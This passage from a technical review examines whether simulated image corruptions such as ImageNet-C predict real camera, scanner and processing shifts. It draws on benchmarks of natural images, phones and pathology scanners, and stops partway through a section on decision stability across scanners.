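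The training rule is easy to satisfy without achieving its purpose. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on small photographs altered by data augmentation. None of the alterations was motion blur, but some overlaid shifted copies of an image, which looks much like motion blur. Networks trained this way did far better on blurred images, while changing the colours during training made no difference.

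Mintun and colleagues then chose ten new corruptions that looked as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the severity until an ordinary ResNet-50 found both sets about equally hard, and compared several augmentation methods:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
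| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions it is barely better than ordinary training. Robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no such gap, so the new corruptions were probably not harder in themselves.

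Many current models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, and plenty of those are already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on anything unfamiliar. They replaced it with six stranger distortions, such as a mosaic that rebuilds each photograph from small pictures of similar colour. The new distortions are harder, but less like what a camera does to an image. The best of the 58 models tested matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of them.

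Researchers still use ImageNet-C, often as a secondary check. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports it beside tests on unaltered images and bases no main claim on it alone. The models ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on the unaltered images, although two of the three kinds of model had only one training run each. According to *CNS-Bench* (2025), the ranking of models also changes with the severity of a contrast corruption, so a hospital or car maker that expects only mild changes could pick the wrong model from the average score.

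### Predicting real shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the largest comparison of simulated and real shifts, found only a weak link between robustness to the two. It tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions and seven tests on unaltered images. One of the seven was ImageNetV2, collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Others used neighbouring video frames, or photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them.

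A model that does well on ordinary photographs usually does well on other photographs too. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve, β, to 78 models that had received no special robustness training. The curve gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted images from a model's accuracy on the ordinary ones. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

ρ = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

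They then checked whether models with high effective robustness on corruptions also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, which when squared means that differences on corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation on ImageNetV2. Results on the other real shifts were similar. A few single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average across corruptions, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to new datasets. The main thing that sometimes helped was a larger and more varied training set.

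This is strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness. It is weaker evidence about instruments, because none of the seven real shifts changes only the camera. ImageNetV2 contains different photographs of different objects, and a model could fail on them for reasons unrelated to how they were taken. By contrast, ImageNet-ES, by Baek and colleagues, varies only the camera settings. Taori and colleagues also say that their results are no reason to give up research on corruptions.

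Results on simulated and real shifts agree much better when the two shifts are similar. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between average performance on simulated corruptions and performance on ACDC, a collection of driving scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. That comparison used performance rather than effective robustness, so part of the correlation may come from some models being better at everything. ACDC is also a poor stand-in for a change of camera, because fog and darkness are conditions of the scene.

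Google Street View offers a closer match to a change of instrument. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced StreetView StoreFronts, which tests whether a network can recognise the type of business from a picture of its front. The training images were taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system. Separate test sets each changed only the year, the country or the camera. Training with varied augmentation helped on ImageNet-C and on the blurry photographs, but the summary of results in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* records no such benefit on StreetView StoreFronts. That summary combines the three changes, so it doesn't show how much depended on the camera.

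Mintun and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because robustness to a simulated corruption should carry over only to real images that resemble the corrupted ones. They did not test this on real images, but it fits the results on blurry photographs. It also implies that a hospital would need simulated corruptions that resemble the differences between its own scanners.

The choice of corruptions is therefore important, and ImageNet-C is a lopsided choice. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far its corruptions duplicate one another. They trained one network on corruption 1 and an identical network on corruption 2, and checked how much each gained on the other's corruption. If gain(1→2) is the improvement on corruption 2 from training on corruption 1, the overlap is:

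Overlap = ½ · [gain(1→2) / gain(2→2) + gain(2→1) / gain(1→1)], or 0 if this is negative

A corruption's overlap with itself is 1. The noises, the blurs and pixelation make up eight of the 15 corruptions, and they overlap heavily because they all damage fine texture. A method can therefore achieve a good mCE by protecting against texture damage, without helping much with the other corruptions. DeepAugment, one of the augmentation methods in the table above, lowered the corruption error by 22 points on those eight and by 10 on the other seven. It made the network worse at handling a plain border around the image and a plain square over part of it, two corruptions that overlap with nothing in ImageNet-C.

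This balance is unfortunate for scanners and stains, since many of their differences are in colour. The 15 corruptions include changes of brightness and contrast but not of hue or saturation.

In a follow-up paper, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for a better selection of corruptions. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by overlap. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. They then drew 1,000 random sets of corruptions for each of several designs and tested 21 models. They compared the models' loss of accuracy on each set with their loss on five collections of unaltered images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a collection of sketches.

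| Set of corruptions | Average correlation with the five real shifts |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (15 corruptions) | 0.702 |
| Two categories, three from each | 0.668 |
| Six categories, one from each | 0.716 |
| Six categories, two from each | 0.740 |
| Six categories, three from each | 0.748 |

Six well-spread corruptions thus predicted slightly more than the 15 in ImageNet-C. Larger sets also predicted better, but making a set less balanced without changing its size lowered the correlation. On ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C had a higher correlation than the balanced sets (0.86 against 0.79), and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

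That 0.86 is far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and the same collection, but the two studies used different models and measures. Taori and colleagues removed the part of the result that ordinary accuracy predicts. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, though they say they checked that the models were comparably accurate on clean images. The higher figure may be relevant for predicting which model will lose less accuracy on new photographs, while the lower one is more useful for judging whether a robustness method has added anything. Neither study shows how well corruptions predict the effect of a new instrument.

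### Medical versions

Medical researchers have designed corruptions specific to their own images. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions in Digital Pathology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses nine: JPEG compression, pixelation, defocus, motion blur, brightness, saturation, hue, pen marks and air bubbles. The three colour changes represent differences in lighting, scanner, stain strength or slide age. Experts reviewed 135 corrupted images from each of two datasets and judged that 127 from the first and 130 from the second could plausibly occur in practice.

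Zhang and colleagues tested 13 networks on two datasets, PatchCamelyon, which contains small pieces of lymph-node slides, and LocalTCT, which contains cervical cells. They tested three of the networks only on LocalTCT. Errors roughly doubled on corrupted images. ResNet-50's error rate rose from 12.5% to 28.8% on PatchCamelyon. A network's confidence should fall as an image gets worse, but 36% to 54% of the comparisons between severities came out in the wrong order, depending on the network and dataset. In one example, a network's confidence rose from 0.71 to 1.00 as the cells blurred.

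Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the corrupted images predict errors on new data better than clean ones do:

| Dataset | Correlation of test error with error on clean validation images | Correlation of test error with error on corrupted validation images |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LocalTCT | −0.02 | 0.45 |

The LocalTCT result is more interesting because its test images came from more than six hospitals that supplied no training or validation images. Performance on corrupted images predicted to some extent which networks would do well there, whereas performance on clean images did not. But each correlation is based on only 30 points, some of which must come from the same network design. Even if all 30 were independent, a measured correlation of 0.45 would be compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.7. The hospitals could also have differed in their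 patients and how they prepared the cells, so the result does not show that the corruptions imitated their equipment.

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) extended the approach to 12 datasets and nine kinds of medical image, with a separate list of corruptions for each dataset. X-rays get noise and changes to the brightness curve, and photographs of skin get the black corners that a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) leaves. Pathology slides get dye deposits, air bubbles, blur, compression, and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation that simulate different lighting and scanners. Dye deposits are local defects, however, and differ greatly from the effect of a staining recipe that turns the whole slide pinker.

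A network's performance on photographs poorly predicted its performance in these tests. ResNet-50's accuracy, with every class weighted equally, fell from 75% to 56%, a much larger drop than AlexNet's. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, fell only from 79% to 72%.

Di Salvo and colleagues also used their corruptions as training augmentation. This raised a small network's average AUC on the corrupted test images from 84.1 to 93.3 on a scale of 100, a gain of 9.2 points. They then repeated the experiment with whole groups of corruptions withheld from training, so that a network tested on blur, for example, had not trained on blur. The gain shrank to 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 from RandAugment, a general-purpose augmentation method that uses no medical knowledge. More than half of the original gain therefore came from training on the kinds of corruption used in the test.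 Such training is sensible if a hospital knows how its next scanner will alter images. However, the benefit depends on the simulation being accurate, and the experiment tested the networks on simulated corruptions, not on images from another scanner.

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested 12 pathology foundation models and two ordinary networks on four sets of tissue images. They used 11 perturbations, among them noise, brightness, compression, changes of stain, blur, rotation and cropping. The software came from *REET* (2022), a toolbox that does not damage images at random. Within a limit on how far an image may change, it searches for the version that causes the model the most trouble. Yajnik and colleagues raised the limit step by step and averaged the AUC over all steps:

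PPI = (1/L) · Σ AUC(τ), summed over L evenly spaced limits τ between 0 and 1

A PPI (Perturbation Performance Index) of 1 would mean a perfect ordering however large the change. The models scored about 0.4 to 0.6 under noise, brightness and compression, 0.6 to 0.75 under changes of stain and colour, and 0.8 to 1.0 under blur, rotation, cropping and zoom. Some scores are below the 0.5 that guessing would achieve because the software uses the correct answer to find the most misleading change for each image. A real scanner does not select changes this way, so these scores better indicate how badly a model can fail than how it would perform in another laboratory.

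Yajnik and colleagues note that perturbations do not capture differences in scanners, staining or patients, so they ran a separate test for those. They grouped the images of each class into five clusters by the similarity of their embeddings, trained on four clusters and tested on the fifth. Compared with a random split, the AUC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on PanNuke. PanNuke's usual splits can put pieces of one slide in both the training and test sets, so its baseline AUC was probably too high. Virchow2 and UNI2, two mid-sized foundation models, did well in both the perturbation and cluster tests. The very large H-Optimus models were among the steadier ones on held-out clusters, but their size did not help under perturbation. Yajnik and colleagues did not calculate how well one test predicts the other.

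The clusters have no known cause. One might contain slides from a particular scanner, another a particular tissue.

### Control and its price

Corruptions are popular mainly because they need no new patients, slides or machines. The correct answers for the original images still apply, and a researcher can increase the damage in small steps, which is rarely possible with real equipment. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used corruptions because its brain scans had no record of which patient group each belonged to, so no group could be held back for testing. It applied noise, blur, uneven brightness and altered contrast, with exactly the same disturbance for every patient at each setting. The corruptions were applied before the step that standardises brightness, so that the model would receive degraded images and not just a rescaling which that step would undo. The paper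 describes the result as a controlled proxy for acquisition shift, not a substitute for new patients.

Corruptions designed for a particular field also have limits. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that handle both images and text, using seven corruptions that imitate faults in recording and processing medical images. All seven are applied to finished images, so they cannot show how a model trained on images from a poor scanner would react to detail that only a better scanner records.

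Most of these tests also apply one corruption at a time. ImageNet-C does so, apart from light JPEG compression when the files are saved, and Di Salvo and colleagues leave combinations to future work. Neither test can therefore show whether the effects of several changes offset or worsen each other.

Standard tests also keep the damage independent of the correct answer. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) instead simulated a corruption on one scanner that depended on the stage of each patient's liver disease. When the training data included images from that scanner, the model's ability to rank patients by stage could improve on the corrupted scanner, by up to 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model could infer the stage from the damage. When the training data excluded that scanner, performance fell in every experiment.

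Neither of the usual scores measures calibration, because mCE counts wrong answers and PPI averages the AUC. Zhang and colleagues did examine confidence, but only whether it falls as the damage increases, and a model can pass that check while all its probabilities are too high. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided using predicted probabilities in a companion test of small image changes because networks differ in calibration. Error counts also depend on whether the test lets a network adapt to the corrupted images. Mintun and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues in which networks made fewer errors after adjusting some internal statistics to those images.

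## Experiments that change the camera and keep the scene

Some researchers have photographed the same picture many times while changing the camera's settings, its software or the camera itself. The correct label stays the same, as it does in a corruption test, but each photograph is a new measurement rather than a damaged copy of a finished image.

### ImageNet-ES

Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES in a completely dark room with a large screen, one camera and two ceiling lamps. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes and photographed each one with the lamps on and with the lamps off. Under each lighting, they took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure and the rest with fixed combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. They used 64 combinations for the 1,000 development pictures and 27 for the 1,000 test pictures. The full set contains 202,000 photographs.

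All three settings change the brightness, and the test set covers a wide range of each:

| Setting | Values in the test set | Brightness, highest against lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | 250, 2,000, 16,000 | 64 times |
| Shutter speed | 1/1000, 1/60, 1/4 second | 250 times |
| Aperture | f/16, f/9, f/5 | about 10 times |

Motion blur from a slow shutter and shallow focus from a wide aperture hardly matter here, because the camera and the picture stay still and the screen is flat. So the settings mostly change brightness and noise. The three ranges together make the brightest combination about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. No picture can be properly exposed at both extremes, and Baek and colleagues say that some photographs lost essential visual features. Those photographs are more like severe corruptions than like the output of another working camera, which would normally adjust its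 exposure to the scene.

### Training on corruptions and training on captures

Baek and colleagues tested whether training on digitally altered images helps with these photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, continuing its training on the 1,000 pictures behind the development set. All versions of the training included cropping, resizing and flipping. Some added basic digital changes to colours and tones, and some also added AugMix and DeepAugment. In half of the experiments, they replaced half of the training images with real captures from the development set, leaving out captures too distorted to recognise.

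| Digital augmentation | Real captures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Basic | no | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Basic, AugMix and DeepAugment | no | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| None | yes | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Basic | yes | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Basic, AugMix and DeepAugment | yes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

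AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. The 1.3-point drop is small and may be due to chance. The lack of any gain on real photographs matters more, given the clear gain on simulated corruptions. Training on real captures without digital augmentation gave the best result on ImageNet-ES, 55.8%, but those captures came from the same room, screen and camera as the test photographs, so the network had already trained on the kind of shift it was tested on.

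Another comparison by Baek and colleagues points the other way. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. The augmented network classified 61.4% of the manually exposed test photographs correctly, against 50.2% for the ordinary one. The difference was larger with automatic exposure, at 53.3% against 32.2%.

This does not contradict the fine-tuning experiment, because the two networks differ in more than augmentation. Baek and colleagues list the augmented network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than the standard ImageNet used to train the ordinary one. The extra pictures, the augmentation or both could explain the gain. The fine-tuning experiment isolates the effect of augmentation better, but applied augmentation to only 1,000 pictures. Augmentation could still help in full training even if it does not help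 in a short fine-tuning.

### Choosing better settings

The settings often mattered more than the model. These are some of the results on ImageNet-ES:

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
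| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

EfficientNet-B0 is small enough to run on a phone, and OpenCLIP-h is more than 100 times larger. With the best setting, the small network did better than the large one did with automatic exposure. But Baek and colleagues identified the best setting from the test results, so the figures for that setting are an upper limit that a user could not expect to reach.

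Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for most models, which is surprising because some of the manual settings are very poor. Baek and colleagues point out that manufacturers design automatic exposure for human viewers. Some of the photographs that ResNet-50 classified best were so pale that people would struggle to make out what they show.

A screen also gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures and photographed the prints under six kinds of lighting. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, contains 192,000 photographs from the same model of camera.

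They also introduced Lens, a method that photographs a scene with several settings and keeps the photograph on which the model is most confident:

chosen setting = the p that maximises max P(c∣x_p), with the maximum taken over the classes c

Here x_p is the photograph taken with setting p. Lens needs no labels and leaves the model unchanged. On ImageNet-ES, a model's confidence had separated right from wrong answers more clearly than a newer method for detecting unfamiliar images. Lens will still choose badly if a poor photograph makes the model confident in a wrong answer. The average results for 12 models were:

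| How the setting was chosen | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES-Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| At random from the 27 manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting for everything | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and model | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The last row overstates what better settings could achieve. It counts a picture as correct if the model gets it right in any of 27 photographs, so some successes are luck. On the screen, this upper limit is even higher than the models' 90.7% accuracy on the original pictures.

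Lens needs 2.41 seconds to take all 27 photographs, which is too long for a moving scene, but only 0.53 seconds to take six at randomly chosen settings. With six photographs instead of 27, the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, fell only from 73.8% to 73.4% on the screen, but from 34.6% to 26.9% on the prints.

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified 87.6% of the original pictures correctly, but only 49.0% when they were photographed from the screen with automatic exposure and 37.7% when they were photographed from prints in the same way. The paper also tested seven methods that adapt a model or its predictions after the photograph is taken. The best reached 58.2% on the screen and 41.7% on the prints. Adding digital changes in hue, saturation and brightness to simulate different exposures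 made all seven methods worse on the screen.

The paper's own method takes 27 photographs at different settings and compares the network's early processing of each one with its processing of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It keeps the five closest matches, makes cropped and flipped copies, and takes a vote among the most certain predictions. This gave 87.9% accuracy on the screen and 67.3% on the prints. The comparison is uneven because the method has 27 photographs, while the automatic exposure methods have one at a time. Voting over all 27 without selection gave 87.3% and 66.4%, so most of the advantage came from having more photographs. The results still support the view that a photograph can lose information that later processing cannot restore.

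### A second look at the printed pictures

The set-up can matter as much as the settings. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the pictures in ImageNet-ES-Diverse and photographed them with a Sony camera instead of the original Canon. They used the same 27 manual settings but varied the size of the print and the zoom. In their small prints, which followed the published description, a typical picture was about 2 centimetres wide. In the large prints it was 13 centimetres wide. The table gives average accuracy for the same 20 pictures:

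| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting for each picture and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet-ES-Diverse photographs | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Printing the same pictures larger raised accuracy with automatic exposure by 32 points, with the camera and lighting unchanged. Much of the apparent difficulty of a test like this can therefore come from detail lost in the prints. Most of the 20 source pictures are 500 pixels wide, but they are only about 280 pixels wide in the original ImageNet-ES-Diverse photographs.

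Lens also lost its advantage over automatic exposure, which had been 21 points on the original photographs, and did slightly worse in all four new set-ups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for the large white page, which would leave the small picture in the middle too dark. They couldn't check this without the uncropped photographs, and the printing, the lighting or the camera's own software could also be responsible. A pilot with four real objects (model cars and toy animals) gave 62.5% for automatic exposure and 51.4% for Lens, but four objects are too few to be conclusive.

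The new photographs also help to explain the earlier results on augmentation. With small prints and automatic exposure, the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 64%, against 20% for the ordinary ResNet-50. With large prints, they scored 71% and 70%. On these 20 pictures, augmentation helped under automatic exposure only when small prints made the image quality poor, as one would expect if it mainly protects against lost detail.

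Simulated corruptions can still help predict which pictures models will misclassify. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, made 18 corrupted versions of each picture behind the two collections. For each of 44 models, they took the pictures that the model classified correctly when uncorrupted and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class across the 18 versions.

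The 20% of pictures ranked riskiest accounted for 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by the model's confidence on the undamaged pictures would have found 58% and 36%. Mild conditions were those in which the models averaged at least 40% accuracy. Under the most extreme print conditions, where they averaged below 20%, the risk ranking was hardly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51. A laboratory could use such a ranking to decide what to photograph first, but not to predict how much accuracy will fall with a new camera.

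### Changing only the processing

Oala and colleagues changed the software that turns sensor readings into an image and kept the lens and sensor the same. They collected unprocessed readings from a microscope and a drone camera and ran them through 12 versions of the software, one for each combination of three ways of filling in missing colours, two ways of sharpening and two ways of removing noise. They then trained a network on the output of one version and tested it on the output of all 12.

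The two tasks were classifying white blood cells and outlining cars in drone images. The car task was scored by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas by their combined area. Oala and colleagues compared the results with common corruptions of medium severity, excluding those unrelated to processing, such as snow and fog.

| Task | Same processing as in training | Different processing | Common corruptions |
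|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (accuracy) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cars (overlap) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The corruptions did far more harm than the changes in processing. But the gap depends on the severity of the corruptions, and medium severity is a convention of the corruption test, not an estimate of how much cameras differ. One of the 12 versions also caused a much larger drop in performance on blood cell classification, which the averages hide.

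The training images that gave the most robust network also differed between the two tests. For blood cells, none of the three best processing versions to train on under changes of processing were among the three best under corruptions. For cars, the two top-three lists had one version in common. Some of this difference may be chance, because most of the versions performed almost equally well on blood cells. Even so, a laboratory that used a corruption test to choose its network could easily choose a different one than if it had tested real changes in processing.

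Oala and colleagues also searched for the processing parameters that would reduce accuracy the most. For blood cells, the riskiest were noise removal and the black level, a constant that the software subtracts from every sensor reading. Changing the blur altered the pixels almost twice as much as changing the black level, but the loss of accuracy was about a third smaller. The visible difference between two images is therefore a poor guide to how much a change in processing will affect accuracy.

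### Five phones and one screen

ImageNet-ES changes the settings of one camera, and Oala and colleagues change only what happens after the sensor. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) changed the whole camera in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They mounted five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and models from LG, HTC and Motorola) in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and each phone photographed them from five angles. One network, MobileNetV2, classified all the photographs.

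Accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But similar accuracy does not mean that the network gets the same pictures right. If it classifies 60 of 100 pictures correctly on each of two phones, the phones could differ on none of the pictures or on as many as 80. Cidon and colleagues therefore measured instability:

Instability = pictures that the network gets right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other / all pictures

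Instability between phones was 14% to 17%. On the pictures where the phones' results differed, the network was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so a user could not rely on its confidence to tell which phone's result was correct. Some instability would occur even without a change of phone. Two photographs taken about a second apart by the same untouched Samsung were classified as "bubble" and "water bottle". But instability was much lower between repeated photographs from one phone than between phones.

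To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues varied one step at a time:

| What changed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.7% |
| Processing software (Photoshop or ImageMagick) | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Phone's processor and operating system | not compared | 0.6% |

The first three tests used raw files from the Samsung and the iPhone. The last test ran the same stored pictures on five other phones and found a small effect. The effect disappeared when the files were PNGs, which suggests that the phones decode JPEGs slightly differently. The percentages can't be added, because the same picture may change its label in several tests.

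Cidon and colleagues conclude that processing and compression explain most of the instability, but another of their experiments makes this less certain. When they converted raw files from the Samsung and the iPhone with the same software, instability fell by only 11.5% of its previous value. The remaining instability could come from the lenses and sensors, or from processing that the phones apply before they save a raw file. Photoshop and ImageMagick are also only stand-ins for phone software.

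Networks can also pick up information about the camera. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that JPEG compression and camera model influence which images a visual foundation model treats as similar. A difference between phones can therefore affect an image's embedding even if nobody notices it in the picture.

Simulated changes did help in the phone study. Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned the network on Samsung photographs and penalized it for responding differently to two versions of a picture. When the second version was the matching iPhone photograph, the penalty reduced instability between the two phones from 7.2% to 3.9%. When they instead made the second version by randomly changing hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and compression digitally, a different form of the penalty reduced instability from 6.6% to 4.5%. The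 test covered only two phones and five kinds of object, but it suggests that digital augmentation can help with a change of camera if it resembles the differences between the cameras.

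## Experiments that scan the same slides on different scanners

A rescan study applies the phone experiment's method to glass slides by scanning the same slides on different scanners. The patient, tissue, stain and diagnosis stay the same, so if a model's output changes, the cause must be the scanner, its software or small random differences between any two scans. In Castro and colleagues' notation, Y and Z are fixed and only P(X∣Z) changes.

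Comparing scanners this way works only if the slide stays the same between scans. Dye fades, so two scans made years apart would differ in stain as well as in scanner. The label should also come from a source other than the scans, because if an expert outlined a tumour on one scanner's image, a model tested against that outline could score better on images from that scanner.

Comparing images of the same tissue also makes scanner effects much easier to detect. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) digitised 48 H&E slides on five scanners (two Leica models and one each from Roche, 3DHistech and Philips). They aligned the images and cropped ten square regions, each 0.8 millimetres wide, from each slide, which gave 480 regions and 2,400 images. They compared the average and spread of the red, green and blue values.

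When images were compared without matching regions, the five scanners overlapped so much that they seemed hardly to differ. When each image was compared with the Leica AT2's image of the same region, the scanners separated clearly, except for the other Leica, the GT450, whose colours still overlapped with those of the AT2. Pieces of tissue differ from one another more than scanners do. For example, if brightness varies by 20 units between regions and a scanner adds 5, the 5 is hard to see across different regions but appears in every pair of images of the same region.

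### Five scanners and 14 networks

The most detailed rescan study is by Thiringer and colleagues. They scanned 384 slides, each from a different patient diagnosed in 2015, on five scanners from three manufacturers, producing 1,920 images. Two scanners were Grundium models, the Ocus20 and the Ocus40, one was a Philips, and the other two were separate units of the same Hamamatsu model. Comparing the two Hamamatsu units serves as a control, because it shows how much results vary between scanners of the same model.

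Thiringer and colleagues compared 14 feature extractors, the networks that turn tiles into embeddings. Thirteen were pathology foundation models and one was a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, all used without further training. To predict diagnoses from the embeddings, they trained small models on separate public data, 825 breast cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Three of the five tasks were to predict whether the tumour carries ER, PR or HER2, with one task for each of these receptors, which guide the choice of drugs. The other two were to tell grade 1 from grade 3 and to tell all three grades apart. For each combination of extractor and task, they trained ten small models on different parts of the data, and they tested all 700 models on all five sets of scans.

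Thiringer and colleagues removed blurred tiles from the training data but not from the rescans, because the filter would have discarded different amounts of tissue on different scanners. The models would then no longer have been tested on the same tissue from each scanner.

### How far the embeddings move

To get one embedding per slide, Thiringer and colleagues averaged the embeddings of its tiles. Their first measure is the cosine distance between the embeddings h₁ and h₂ of one slide on two scanners:

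Cosine distance = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (|h₁| |h₂|)

Cosine distance is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The two Hamamatsu units had the smallest average distance of the ten scanner pairs with every extractor. UNI and UNI2-h, two large foundation models, had the largest distances overall, and these were largest between the Ocus20 and the Philips.

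The ResNet-50 had the smallest distance, but only because it gave every slide nearly the same embedding. A small distance is therefore not always a good sign, since an extractor that returned identical numbers for every image would have a distance of 0 and be useless.

The nearest-neighbour match rate avoids this problem. It is the share of slides on one scanner whose closest embedding, among all 384 slides on another scanner, comes from the same slide. Random guessing would give about 0.3%. The match rate was almost perfect for every extractor between the two Hamamatsu units. Between the Ocus20 and the Philips, it was 81.8% for CONCHv1.5, a model trained on images and text, and 25.8% for Phikon-v2, a model trained on images alone. With Phikon-v2, about three quarters of the slides were closer to another patient's slide than to their own second scan.

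A scanner that shifts all embeddings the same way can lower the match rate by moving a slide next to another patient's slide, even though the slides keep their positions relative to each other. Thiringer and colleagues therefore also calculated the distances between all pairs of patients on each scanner and correlated these distances between scanners, a measure called the Mantel correlation. H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate the larger H-Optimus-0, had the highest correlation. Virchow had the lowest, so changing the scanner also altered which patients had similar Virchow embeddings.

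Virchow even separated the two Hamamatsu units, whose images people cannot tell apart. The separation was weak in single tiles and clearer in whole slides, probably because averaging the tiles evens out differences in tissue but keeps the scanner's effect, which all the tiles share.

Scanners leave much the same traces in embeddings from one set of patients to the next. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from the embeddings of bowel cancer slides from one clinical trial. On slides from another trial, it identified which of five scanners was used with 98.6% to 100% accuracy, depending on which of eight foundation models had produced the embeddings. This shows that the embeddings contain information about the scanner, but not that a model predicting a diagnosis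 would use it.

### Stable rankings and shifted probabilities

Most of the small models performed well across scanners as measured by AUC. Thiringer and colleagues found similar AUCs for all the extractors built on vision transformers, and scanner differences were mostly small. The main exception was grading, where most extractors did worse on the Ocus20. That scanner magnifies 20 times and the others 40 times, so it may record less detail, although all tiles were rescaled to the same pixel size.

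"Stable" here partly means that the test could not detect a difference. Thiringer and colleagues computed a separate confidence interval for each scanner's AUC, which ignores that every scanner scanned the same slides. A paired comparison could detect smaller changes. The HER2 result is especially uncertain because only 8.8% of the patients, at most 34 people, were positive.

The decisions were less stable than the AUCs. To measure this, Thiringer and colleagues treated the five scanners as five judges of each slide and calculated Fleiss' kappa:

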